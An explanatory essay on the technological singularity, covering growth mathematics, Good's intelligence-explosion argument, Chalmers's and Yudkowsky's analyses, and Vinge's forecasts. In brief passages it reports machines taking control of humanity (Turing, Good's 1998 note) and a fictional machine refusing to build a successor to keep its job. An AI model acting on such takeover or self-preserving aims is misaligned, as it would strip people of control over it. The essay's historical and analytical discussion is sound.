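# The technological singularity: what it first meant, how it has been dated, and how it is used in claims about national competition

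## What a singularity is, in mathematics and in talk about technology

The technological singularity is the idea that machines more intelligent than people would speed up progress so much that human affairs could not go on as before and nobody could predict them with the old models. I. J. Good, a British statistician, gave the usual argument for it in 1965, which is that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the name in essays published in 1983 and 1993. Forecasters have since estimated when the singularity would happen, some by asking experts and some by fitting curves to past growth. Company heads and government officials now use the word too, sometimes about a particular country.

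The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics, where it has narrower meanings. Much of the confusion about the technological singularity comes from mixing up those meanings.

### A formula with no answer

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula stops giving a finite value or breaks down in some other way. A simple example is 1/x. The formula gives 1 at x = 1, 10 at x = 0.1, and 1,000 at x = 0.001. At x = 0 it has no value, because no number multiplied by 0 equals 1.

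If the variable in a formula is time, the singularity has a date. For example, 20/(20 − t), where t is the number of years from now, equals 1 today, 2 after ten years and 20 after nineteen years. It is undefined at year 20. Anyone who believes that a formula of this kind describes the growth of something real can calculate the year in which the formula becomes undefined.

### The centre of a black hole, and its edge

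Physicists use "singularity" for a breakdown in space and time. The standard example lies inside a black hole, a region whose gravity is so strong that not even light gets out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) explains that once a body has collapsed far enough, no force can stop it from collapsing further, and general relativity (Einstein's theory of gravity) predicts that a singularity will form from the collapsing matter. Physicists have not agreed on a strict definition, but by the most widely accepted criterion, a spacetime is singular if some path through it stops after a finite length and cannot continue.

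The event horizon, which is distinct from the singularity, is the surface of no return around the black hole. Light that starts inside it never reaches anyone outside. If the Sun shrank to a black hole, its horizon would be about three kilometres from the centre. For the Earth, the distance would be a little under one centimetre. Suppose a woman falls in while flashing a light at every tick of her watch. People watching from a safe distance receive the flashes at longer and longer intervals, and never receive the one she sends as she crosses the horizon. She notices nothing unusual as she crosses, and no local measurement could tell her where the horizon is.

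Many writers on technology use "singularity" to mean a horizon, a point in the future past which they cannot see because minds greater than theirs would be making the decisions. This claim doesn't require any quantity to become infinite. Someone can hold that life after superhuman machines is unforeseeable and also think that every measurable quantity will stay modest. One can also fit a curve that reaches infinity at some future date and still describe in some detail what people will be doing after that date.

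### Two ways of growing

The claims that do involve an infinity rest on a particular kind of growth, which people often confuse with the exponential kind.

Exponential growth follows the law dx/dt = kx, which means that the speed at which x grows is proportional to x. Money grows this way at a fixed rate of interest. The solution is x = x₀e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting amount, and the doubling time is about 0.69/k, whatever the size of x. Because x is finite at every date, an exponential curve has no singularity. It also has no special bend where it "takes off", since the apparent bend moves when one redraws the graph on a different scale.

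Hyperbolic growth follows the law dx/dt = kx², so the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to x. This can happen when the thing that grows also helps produce its own growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), a mathematical paper from Oxford University's AI governance initiative, gives the example of Michael Kremer's 1993 model of very long-run history, in which the population growth rate was roughly proportional to population size.

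To find how long x takes to get from x₀ to some higher level, add up the time that each small step takes. The time for a step is the size of the step divided by the speed, so the total is the integral of 1/(kx²), which comes to

(1/k) × (1/x₀ − 1/x).

As x grows without limit, 1/x approaches zero and t approaches 1/(kx₀), so x reaches infinity at that finite time. The same expression gives 1/(2kx₀) as the time for the first doubling, from x₀ to 2x₀. The next doubling starts from twice the level, so it takes half as long.

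Suppose the first doubling takes 10 years. The second then takes 5, the third 2.5 and the fourth 1.25. The sum 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ... approaches 20, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. The formula gives the same result, since 1/(kx₀) is 20 years when 1/(2kx₀) is 10. With x₀ = 1, the solution is the expression 20/(20 − t) from above.

| Years from now | Doubling every 10 years | First doubling in 10 years, each later one in half the time |
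|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 18.75 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 20 | 4 | no finite value |

The two columns are so close for the first ten years that a forecaster with noisy data might not be able to tell them apart. Nearly all of the difference comes at the end of the 20 years. On the hyperbolic law, x is about a thousand times its starting level with one week left, and about a million times its starting level with ten minutes left. The exponential takes 100 years to reach a thousand times its starting level.

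Ray Solomonoff, a computer scientist, applied this reasoning to AI in 1985, and Ord retells his example. Human engineers had been doubling the speed of computers at regular intervals. If AI systems took over the engineering and ran on the computers they improved, each doubling would also make the engineers twice as fast, so the next doubling would take half the time. If the first doubling took two years, the total time for all the doublings would be 2 + 1 + ½ + ... = 4 years.

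Ord shows that growth faster than exponential does not always reach infinity at a finite date. It does in the family of laws that economists usually work with, dx/dt = kxʳ, whenever r is above 1. But if x grows at the speed x log x, it outruns every exponential and still stays finite at every date. The general test is the one used above for the square law, which is to add up the time for every step from here to infinity and see whether the total is finite. Rising growth rates do not guarantee a singularity either. A quantity that grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after, and kept to that pattern, would never reach one. On Ord's analysis, returns over a limited stretch of time are not enough to tell whether a process will reach a singularity, which is a reason for caution about dates based on an accelerating trend.

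### What an infinity in a formula usually means

In the hyperbolic example, the thirtieth doubling would take less than a second. If x stands for factory output or the number of trained engineers, x must stop growing this way long before then.

Scientists generally take infinities like this as a sign that the theory is inadequate for the conditions in which they appear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several old examples, including one from Newton's theory, in which the gravitational potential of a point-sized particle becomes infinite. No one seriously thinks this happens in nature. Many physicists see the singularities in general relativity the same way and hope that a quantum theory of gravity will remove them, though others accept that space and time may really have such edges.

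People who model AI progress mostly doubt that the modelled quantity will actually go to infinity. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes it will, and he gives a reason why it should not. AI improves in rounds, and each round takes some time, which he calls the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit in before any given date, and a limited number of finite gains has a finite total, however large each gain is. The quantity can reach infinity by a given date only if the generation time falls towards zero quickly enough.

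Ord thinks this highly unlikely. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, but developing better training methods takes months, and building a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines would take decades. He finds it plausible that progress would follow a stretched S-curve, speeding up for a while, settling into a very fast exponential as the rounds approached their minimum length, and then flattening out below some ceiling.

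The hyperbolic formula can still be useful. It may fit well through a rise of many orders of magnitude in a short time and fail only near the end. The year in which it reaches infinity is the latest year in which it could still hold. Forecasting what will happen in the world that year requires further argument.

A quantity can also become infinite without anything remarkable happening, so it helps to know what the quantity is before worrying about it. When Karl Schwarzschild published the first mathematical description of a black hole in 1916, his equations had a singularity at the event horizon as well as at the centre. Physicists took decades to establish that the one at the horizon came from his choice of coordinates. Ord constructs a parallel case for AI. Engineers often measure a machine by the average time it runs between failures. If an AI system became perfectly reliable at some set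 of tasks, that time would become infinite, but the percentage of tasks done correctly would only rise from somewhere above 99% to 100%.

In ordinary use, the word no longer implies an infinity. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), notes that only hyperbolic growth leads to an actual singularity, but that people commonly use the word for the outcome of any very rapid rise in AI capability. The report's glossary gives both senses.

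### AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Discussions of the singularity often use three other terms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that matches people at most intellectual work. A superintelligence is a system far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

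Writers disagree widely about where the thresholds lie. Genewein and colleagues set AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They set superintelligence far above the level of the best person. Such a system should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and should need perhaps a tenth of the time.

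*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as something that a whole research operation can do, with people, AI agents, automated tests and computing hardware all taking part. It does not have to be a single program rewriting its own code. The gains from one round must increase the capacity to make gains in the next, so the fact that AI systems write more and more of a laboratory's code does not show that recursive self-improvement is happening there. Ord uses the term more broadly, to include cases where people still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon taper off.

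*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, an intelligence explosion (Good's name for the runaway) as the process, and the singularity as the supposed end state. Evidence for the mechanism is therefore not enough to establish the end state. A company could use AI systems to improve AI systems for years and get steady progress rather than a runaway.

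### What event, what date, and who undergoes it

To understand a prediction that the singularity will come in a certain year, a reader also needs to know what event the speaker means and who or what would undergo it.

"The singularity" can mean the arrival of AGI or of superintelligence, or the moment when AI research becomes automated. It can also mean a point past which prediction fails, or the point at which a growth formula goes to infinity. Some of these could happen without the others.

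The date depends on that choice. A forecaster might expect a machine equal to the median person in a few years and one that outdoes an entire research field much later, and could give either date when asked about "the singularity". If the comparison with black holes holds, a horizon is also hard to date, because the falling woman cannot tell when she crosses it. Anyone who announces that we have just passed one should therefore explain how they know.

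Speakers variously describe a machine, humanity, an economy or a country as undergoing a singularity. In the growth laws, it is whatever x measures, and a result for one x does not automatically carry over to another. Ord points out that even unlimited computing efficiency might leave an AI system weak at tasks where nobody has a clear way of grading the answers. Likewise, a result about machines does not automatically apply to a country. If x is the capability of AI systems that anyone in the world can rent, its growth is not specific to any country, so a claim about one country needs an x that the country has and its neighbours lack.

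## Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion

The mathematicians John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam talked about a singularity in human history some years before Good's paper appeared. Von Neumann, a founder of game theory and computer science, died in 1957, and his friend Ulam mentioned the conversation in a memoir the next year, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). They had discussed how technology and ways of life kept changing faster, and Ulam wrote that the human race seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity", after which life could not continue in its familiar form.

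The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase of von Neumann, though writers often credit the phrase to von Neumann himself. Ulam puts other remarks of von Neumann's on the same page in quotation marks, but not this one, and he doesn't say which of them chose the word "singularity". In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function neither settles towards a value nor runs off to infinity. That meaning would suit a claim about unpredictability, though Ulam doesn't say whether they meant the technical term.

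Ulam describes the human race as approaching the singularity, but he gives no date for it and doesn't mention intelligent machines in connection with it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) therefore took von Neumann to be thinking of ordinary progress and not of superhuman minds, which Vinge considered essential. The argument about superhuman machines came from Good.

### What Good argued

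Good had worked with the computing pioneer Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime code-breaking centre. According to the timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control. Muehlhauser dates Good's first description of an intelligence explosion to 1959.

Three years later, Good (1962) gave the steps in more detail in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined that engineers would begin with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the expense, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a little more money, a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good expected an "explosive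 development in science" to follow. In a note, he explained that "explosive" meant far faster than anything before it in any science, so his claim was about speed and did not involve infinity.

Good made the argument in one paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Most of the paper is about how the brain might store memories and meanings, which Good thought engineers would need to understand better. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

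Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to ...". On this wording, people would not have to know beforehand how to control the machine, because they would learn that from the machine itself. Chalmers and Yudkowsky, both discussed below, quote the paragraph without this condition, but *Technological Singularity*, a version of Vinge's 1993 essay, includes it.

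Good also answered two objections. B. V. Bowden, a computer pioneer, had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human intelligence would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the price. His reply needs a figure like this, because otherwise nobody would have a reason to pay for the human-level machine, but he gave no evidence for it. The other objection came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

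He was less sure that any of this would be good for people. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. A few pages later, he cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth 100,000 million pounds or more to the world, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". It might give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make the race redundant.

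### The forecast, and the word Good didn't use

In his conclusions, Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that it would transform society "in an unimaginable way". Three years earlier, he had guessed the date would be 1978.

The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. Good had claimed only that one was more likely than not to be built by then, so the missed date doesn't prove that his estimate was unreasonable in 1965, but he had very little to base it on. He had an argument about what would happen after the first ultraintelligent machine was built, but no comparable argument about how long building it would take. The missed date therefore doesn't affect his argument for an intelligence explosion.

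Good expected the machine to be a very large artificial neural network that learned from reinforcement and handled ordinary language well, which fairly describes much of the AI built since. He also thought that tiny radio transmitters might connect its artificial neurons, an idea that later AI did not adopt.

History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* is one of several accounts that trace the singularity to this paper. Tracing the mechanism to Good is reasonable, but he called it an intelligence explosion, not a singularity. His claim is also narrower than Ulam's report, because the explosion is in machine intelligence and the effects on society come afterwards. He comes closest to describing a horizon past which prediction fails in the introduction, where he remarks that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones, "and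 who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

### Chalmers's version

Good thought that the explosion followed "unquestionably" from his definition. The philosopher David Chalmers laid the argument out in premises so that a sceptic would have to say which one was false. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

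1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers avoids defining the term as anything that would prevent a singularity, because that would make the conclusion nearly empty.

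Chalmers's timing is much looser than Good's. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was somewhat more likely than not to arrive before 2100, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, and if people can eventually emulate it closely enough, the emulation will behave as intelligently as the original. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to do it faster. Someone could reject these arguments by holding that the brain does something no artificial system could reproduce, or that evolution needed an extraordinary amount of luck. Chalmers considers both positions unlikely, though he doesn't think the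 matter is entirely settled.

The second premise depends on how engineers reach human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks extendible, since engineers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. So the premise is plausible if AI comes from machine learning, but needs an extra step if it comes from emulation.

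The third premise is Good's argument. The first round of improvement is easier to defend than later ones. If people design a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design a better machine than any that people can design. People designed this machine, so it can design one better than itself.

Even this argument has a gap, because Good compared the machine with any one person, while large teams build computers. A machine could outdo every individual engineer and still be worse at the job than the thousands of engineers who had produced it together. The gap might close if many copies of the machine worked together, or if Good meant a large enough margin by "far" in his definition.

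The second machine is more intelligent than the first, but the process continues only if it is also a better designer by a large enough margin. Chalmers calls the assumption that it will be the proportionality thesis, under which an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument. If it holds at every step, the conclusion follows by mathematical induction, because each step guarantees the next.

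For the conclusion to follow, the thesis only has to hold until machines reach superintelligence. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence and each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, that takes 49 generations.

### Why the returns decide it

Suppose instead that the thesis fails early. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% improvement that leads to only a 5% improvement in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in this series designs a better machine than itself, exactly as Good said it would. The total improvement is

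1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × ...,

which levels off at about 1.21. Infinitely many generations of self-improvement would end with a machine 21% more intelligent than the one that started.

The reason is that the percentages, like the shrinking doubling times of hyperbolic growth, add up to a finite total, which here is 20. Compounding adds only a little to that. If the percentages had an infinite total, the product would grow without limit, though possibly extremely slowly. The last column of the table shows an example, with gains of 10%, then a half of 10%, a third of 10%, a quarter of 10%, and so on.

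| Generations | 10% every time | Each gain half the one before | Gains of 10%, 10%/2, 10%/3, 10%/4 ... |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.21 | 1.56 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 1.21 | 1.67 |

In the last column, intelligence has no upper limit but takes more than 600 generations to double. Whether that counts as an explosion depends on how long a generation lasts. So the claim that each machine can build a better one is compatible with runaway growth, very slow growth, and growth that stops almost at once, and Good doesn't distinguish between these in his paragraph.

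Faster machines wouldn't raise the limit on intelligence if the gains halve with each generation. Chalmers notes that if every generation is also twice as fast as the last, as in Solomonoff's example, infinitely many generations could fit into a few years. Intelligence would then approach 1.21 times the starting level in a few years instead of a few centuries. He also points out that a slightly more intelligent machine running enormously faster would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. That seems right, since a thousand years of good engineering done in a month would be a shock even if none of the engineers were a genius.

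Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious of what he calls structural obstacles, but he leans towards thinking that returns will hold up. His evidence is that small differences in ability between people make large differences to what they can design, as with Turing, who could design a computer when the average person could not. This is some reason to expect large gains from the first few steps beyond human level. It is weaker evidence about the twentieth step, because earlier designers may have already found the easy improvements and left harder problems for later ones.

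He considers two other structural obstacles but finds little reason to believe that either exists. The first is that human intelligence could already be close to the highest possible, though it would be surprising if evolution had stopped there. The second is that people could be just below the level at which a mind can design something cleverer than itself.

Expressing gains in intelligence as percentages requires a scale, and IQ can't provide one because it only places a person relative to other people. The choice of scale also affects whether growth looks compounding or steady. Machines that score 1, 2, 4 and 8 on one scale would score 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a logarithmic one. Chalmers therefore restricts the argument to scales that roughly match our intuitions about intelligence.

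Chalmers also restates the argument without relying on intelligence. It needs only a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, if better programmers can write programs that are better programmers still. But runaway growth in programming ability matters to the rest of the world only insofar as it increases other abilities too. Chalmers calls the possible failure of that link a correlation obstacle. He finds it easier to believe that an explosion would increase scientific ability than happiness or wisdom.

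Some of the remaining obstacles, or defeaters, are circumstantial, such as a global war or an energy shortage. Others are motivational. People might decide not to build AI+, governments might forbid it, or the machines might conclude that creating their own successors is not in their interests. A single AI+ that badly wanted to create greater ones could overcome much of this if it came first, though other AI+ systems might hold it back if it came later. Chalmers thinks motivation is the most likely thing to prevent a singularity.

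### What one would have to measure

Philosophical argument can't settle how quickly the gains shrink. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to turn the question into one that evidence could help answer. He calls the unknown quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment". A system uses its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and the return is the additional thinking that these make possible.

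He explains the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago in December 1942. A chain reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons arrived late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

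In the table above, a constant 10% gain corresponds to a k of 1.1, because each increase in intelligence is 1.1 times the size of the last. For the halving gains, k is a little over 0.5. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that minds behave like uranium. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate in advance when the reaction would sustain itself, but nobody understands thinking well enough to do the same for intelligence.

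Yudkowsky describes three possibilities. If k is below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". For many problems in computer science, each equal step of improvement requires multiplying the computing power, so the return on work w might be only log(w). A million units of work would then return about 14 (using natural logarithms). Adding 14 to a million makes almost no difference to the next round, and progress stalls. Yudkowsky imagines that life would then continue mostly as before for centuries.

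If k is just above 1, Yudkowsky calls the result "intelligence combustion". The evidence for this is that the world economy has grown roughly exponentially for many decades, although it is full of intelligent people who constantly reinvest their discoveries. On this view, any single AI system would contribute very little compared with billions of people, and growth would speed up gradually as AI systems did more of the work. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Yudkowsky cites here, predicted that the world economy would eventually double in somewhere between a month and a year.

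The argument for an explosion, meaning a k far above 1, starts from the fact that people have never been able to use their discoveries to make their own brains bigger or faster, whereas an AI system could do the equivalent. Yudkowsky adds that human ancestors don't seem to have needed exponentially more evolution for each further gain in intelligence, though he admits in a footnote that his short version of this argument is "incredibly oversimplified". The disagreement with the combustion view is partly about whether to reason from economic growth, in which knowledge accumulated while brains stayed the same, or from human evolution, in which brains changed, though neither involved minds redesigning themselves.

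He proposed that each side write down its return curve and say which past observations would prove it wrong. The evidence could include human evolution, the growth of computing power and the improvement of chess programs over time. This was a research programme, and he presented the question as an open problem. He also suspected that some of the things people most want to know, such as the date of an intelligence explosion, can't be worked out in advance.

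### Good's change of mind

Good was fairly relaxed about national rivalry in 1962. He thought there should eventually be only one ultraintelligent machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might conflict. But if America and Russia built the first two, he supposed that the machines would hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to join together. He called this a possible route to world government.

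By 1998 Good seems to have become much gloomier. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat reports this in his book *Our Final Invention*; the relevant chapter also appeared online as *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good had to supply a biography for an award he was receiving from the IEEE Computer Society, an engineers' association. He wrote it in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. After Good's death, his former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave Barrat a copy.

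In the passage Barrat prints, Good recalls that he wrote his opening sentence about the survival of man during the Cold War, and says he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thinks international competition makes it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and that people are lemmings.

Good only suspected that the word "survival" should be replaced, so accounts that say he replaced it are slightly too strong. As far as Barrat reports, he never published a corrected version of the argument. Virginia Tech, his old university, reprinted the opening of the paper in 2005 with "survival" still in place, as one would expect of a reprint. Barrat, whose own book argues that the explosion would end badly, calls Good's note a U-turn, but the change was smaller than that. Good had already written in 1965 that the machine's value could be positive or negative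 and that people might become redundant, and by 1998 he had added a reason why nobody would stop developing it.

Chalmers heard the same reason when he discussed the singularity with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. They considered whether the American government might try to prevent the creation of AI or AI+ because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, since holding back would make a foreign power more likely to create it first. If they and Good were right, competition between countries weakens the defeaters that Chalmers thought most likely to prevent an explosion, but it does not raise the returns.

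## Vinge's singularity of 1983 and 1993

Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, as he recalled in a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. He then wrote a short column for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the column under that month and describes it as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005) gives the same month and places the column on page 10. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* misdates it to January 1993.

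In the central passage, reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that human history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He gave no date there beyond "soon". He was partly describing a problem he faced as a science fiction writer. Anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead, he said, had to put a nuclear war in between, because otherwise progress would have made the world unintelligible to the reader.

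Vinge compared the singularity to the centre of a black hole, although his point, that nobody can see past a certain moment, fits the event horizon better. In 1998 he explained that he had taken from physics the idea of a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it. He didn't mean that anything becomes infinite, and he agreed with one critic that the suggestion of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of the name.

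### The definition of 1993

Vinge set the idea out at length in March 1993 at VISION-21, a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he argued that technology was about to create entities with greater than human intelligence, and that progress would be much faster once they were driving it. He called this event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

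Vinge expected rapid progress mainly because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests each variation in the real world over generations. People can ask "what if?" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would open a gap as large as the one between people and the lower animals. He added Good's point that these machines might create still more intelligent ones on a shorter time scale.

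Vinge wrote that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and that without it people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. Rapid progress alone would not be a singularity in his sense, even if human scientists cured every disease and made energy almost free within ten years.

He also distinguished "weakly superhuman" minds, which are like human minds but faster, from "strongly superhuman" minds, which are better in some way that speed alone can't produce. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would produce any human insight. He believed that most speculation about superintelligence concerned the weak kind, but that the strong kind was a better guide to life after the singularity. Strongly superhuman minds might copy and merge parts of themselves, or grow and shrink to suit a problem,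 which would make it unclear what counted as one person.

### Four routes

In the 1993 paper Vinge named four ways in which superhuman intelligence might come about. They differ in who or what would become superhuman.

| Route | What becomes superhuman |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | A computer that is "awake" |
| Networks | A large computer network, perhaps together with its users |
| Interfaces | People working in very close connection with computers |
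| Biology | People whose natural intellect science has improved |

Vinge thought the singularity could happen to people, not only to machines as in Good's explosion. He suspected that this route would be easier, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. He called work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and said that much of it was going on unrecognized. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and he thought the internet was progressing so quickly that it might bring on the singularity first.

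Vinge had hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence was safer than building intelligent machines, but he gave up that hope. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplified individuals would form a rather sinister elite. Vinge added that millions of years of evolution have made people treat competition as deadly, and that a creature built from scratch might be kinder.

### Two dates, and the hardware behind them

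In the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge wrote that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023, and that the human era would end shortly after. In the body of the paper, he predicted that superhuman intelligence would actually be created within that period. He then cited his acquaintance Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the past thirty years. Because a forecast of "thirty years from now" can be repeated indefinitely, Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

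Vinge's thirty-year figure is a prediction, whereas 2005 to 2030 is a range outside which he would be surprised. He attached no probability to either. The range has not yet ended, and an arrival in 2028 would fall within it but make the prediction wrong. The prediction in the body of the paper has failed, since no entity of greater than human general intelligence existed in 2023. The abstract's prediction is harder to judge because "technological means" might refer to sufficiently powerful hardware, and somebody could argue that the hardware existed by 2023 and only the software was missing.

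Both dates are based largely on a trend in computer hardware. Vinge relied on the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* plotted the growth of computing power and estimated when it would equal the brain's. Three of the four routes depend on better computers, and Vinge thought it was probably foolish to expect human-level AI before the hardware was as powerful as a brain.

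Nobody knew how much computing power would match the human brain. Vinge reported on a workshop held by the computer company Thinking Machines Corporation in August 1992. Most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years (between about 2002 and 2032). A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do much more computing than generally assumed, in which case the computers might fall short by a factor of as much as ten billion.

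If computers double in power every two years, a thousandfold gap takes ten doublings to close, which gives a date around 2012. A gap of ten billion takes 33 doublings, which gives a date around 2058. One uncertain fact about neurons can therefore move the date by nearly half a century, even if hardware keeps improving at the same rate.

Vinge's range is nearly the same as the majority view at the workshop. But he also expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. If hardware might not match the brain until 2032, then 2030 is an early deadline for the finished machine. Unlike Good, Vinge had a measured curve to extrapolate, but only for hardware.

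### What he expected to see on the way

Vinge thought that science-fiction writers had felt the first effects, because their job is to work out what technology may do. In the 1993 paper he wrote that they increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future", and he expected people in other creative fields to feel it too. He predicted that automation would take over increasingly high-level work, leaving the truly productive jobs to a shrinking elite and fulfilling the old predictions of technological unemployment. He also expected radical ideas to spread faster. When he started writing, an idea of his might take decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

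Vinge expected the singularity's arrival to surprise people, possibly including the researchers responsible. He imagined them protesting that all their earlier models had been catatonic and that they were "just tweaking some parameters".

Several of these symptoms could easily occur without a singularity. Automation can displace workers for decades and still stop well short of superhuman intelligence. In 1998 Vinge offered a better test, based on how engineers built very large systems. He would bet against a singularity if they kept specifying every step, but thought one was probably on its way if they turned to unpredictable, biological methods to get the performance they wanted. In that case, the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms in ten or fifteen years. Neural networks, which engineers train on data instead of programming step by step, fit the description fairly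 well, though they came to dominate AI somewhat later than he suggested. He also proposed watching whether the best research organizations stopped running short of scientists and engineers.

### What it would look like if it never came

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge said there might never be a singularity if neurons turned out to be far more powerful than most people thought, or if the philosophers who denied that machines could think were right. Hardware performance would then begin to level off in the early 2000s, because each generation of chips is more complicated than the last and engineers who could not automate the design work would eventually be unable to keep up. People would have some very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up". He thought that this would probably look like a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

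By 1998 Vinge considered software the most likely obstacle to the singularity. He made up a rule, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum possible effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Ten doublings of that power, roughly a thousandfold increase, would therefore give only ten equal steps of improvement. He offered the rule as the kind of explanation that analysts in 2050 might give for why the singularity had obviously been impossible. He did not claim that it was true, and he admitted that he hadn't said how to measure effectiveness.

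*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) describes this scenario in more detail. Ambitious software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can disguise it. Customers stop buying hardware that nobody can fully use, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law (the regular doubling of what fits on a chip) ends without hitting a physical barrier. Data storage, which is simple and regular, stagnates last. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined nerds in old people's homes in 2040 asking where the singularity was.

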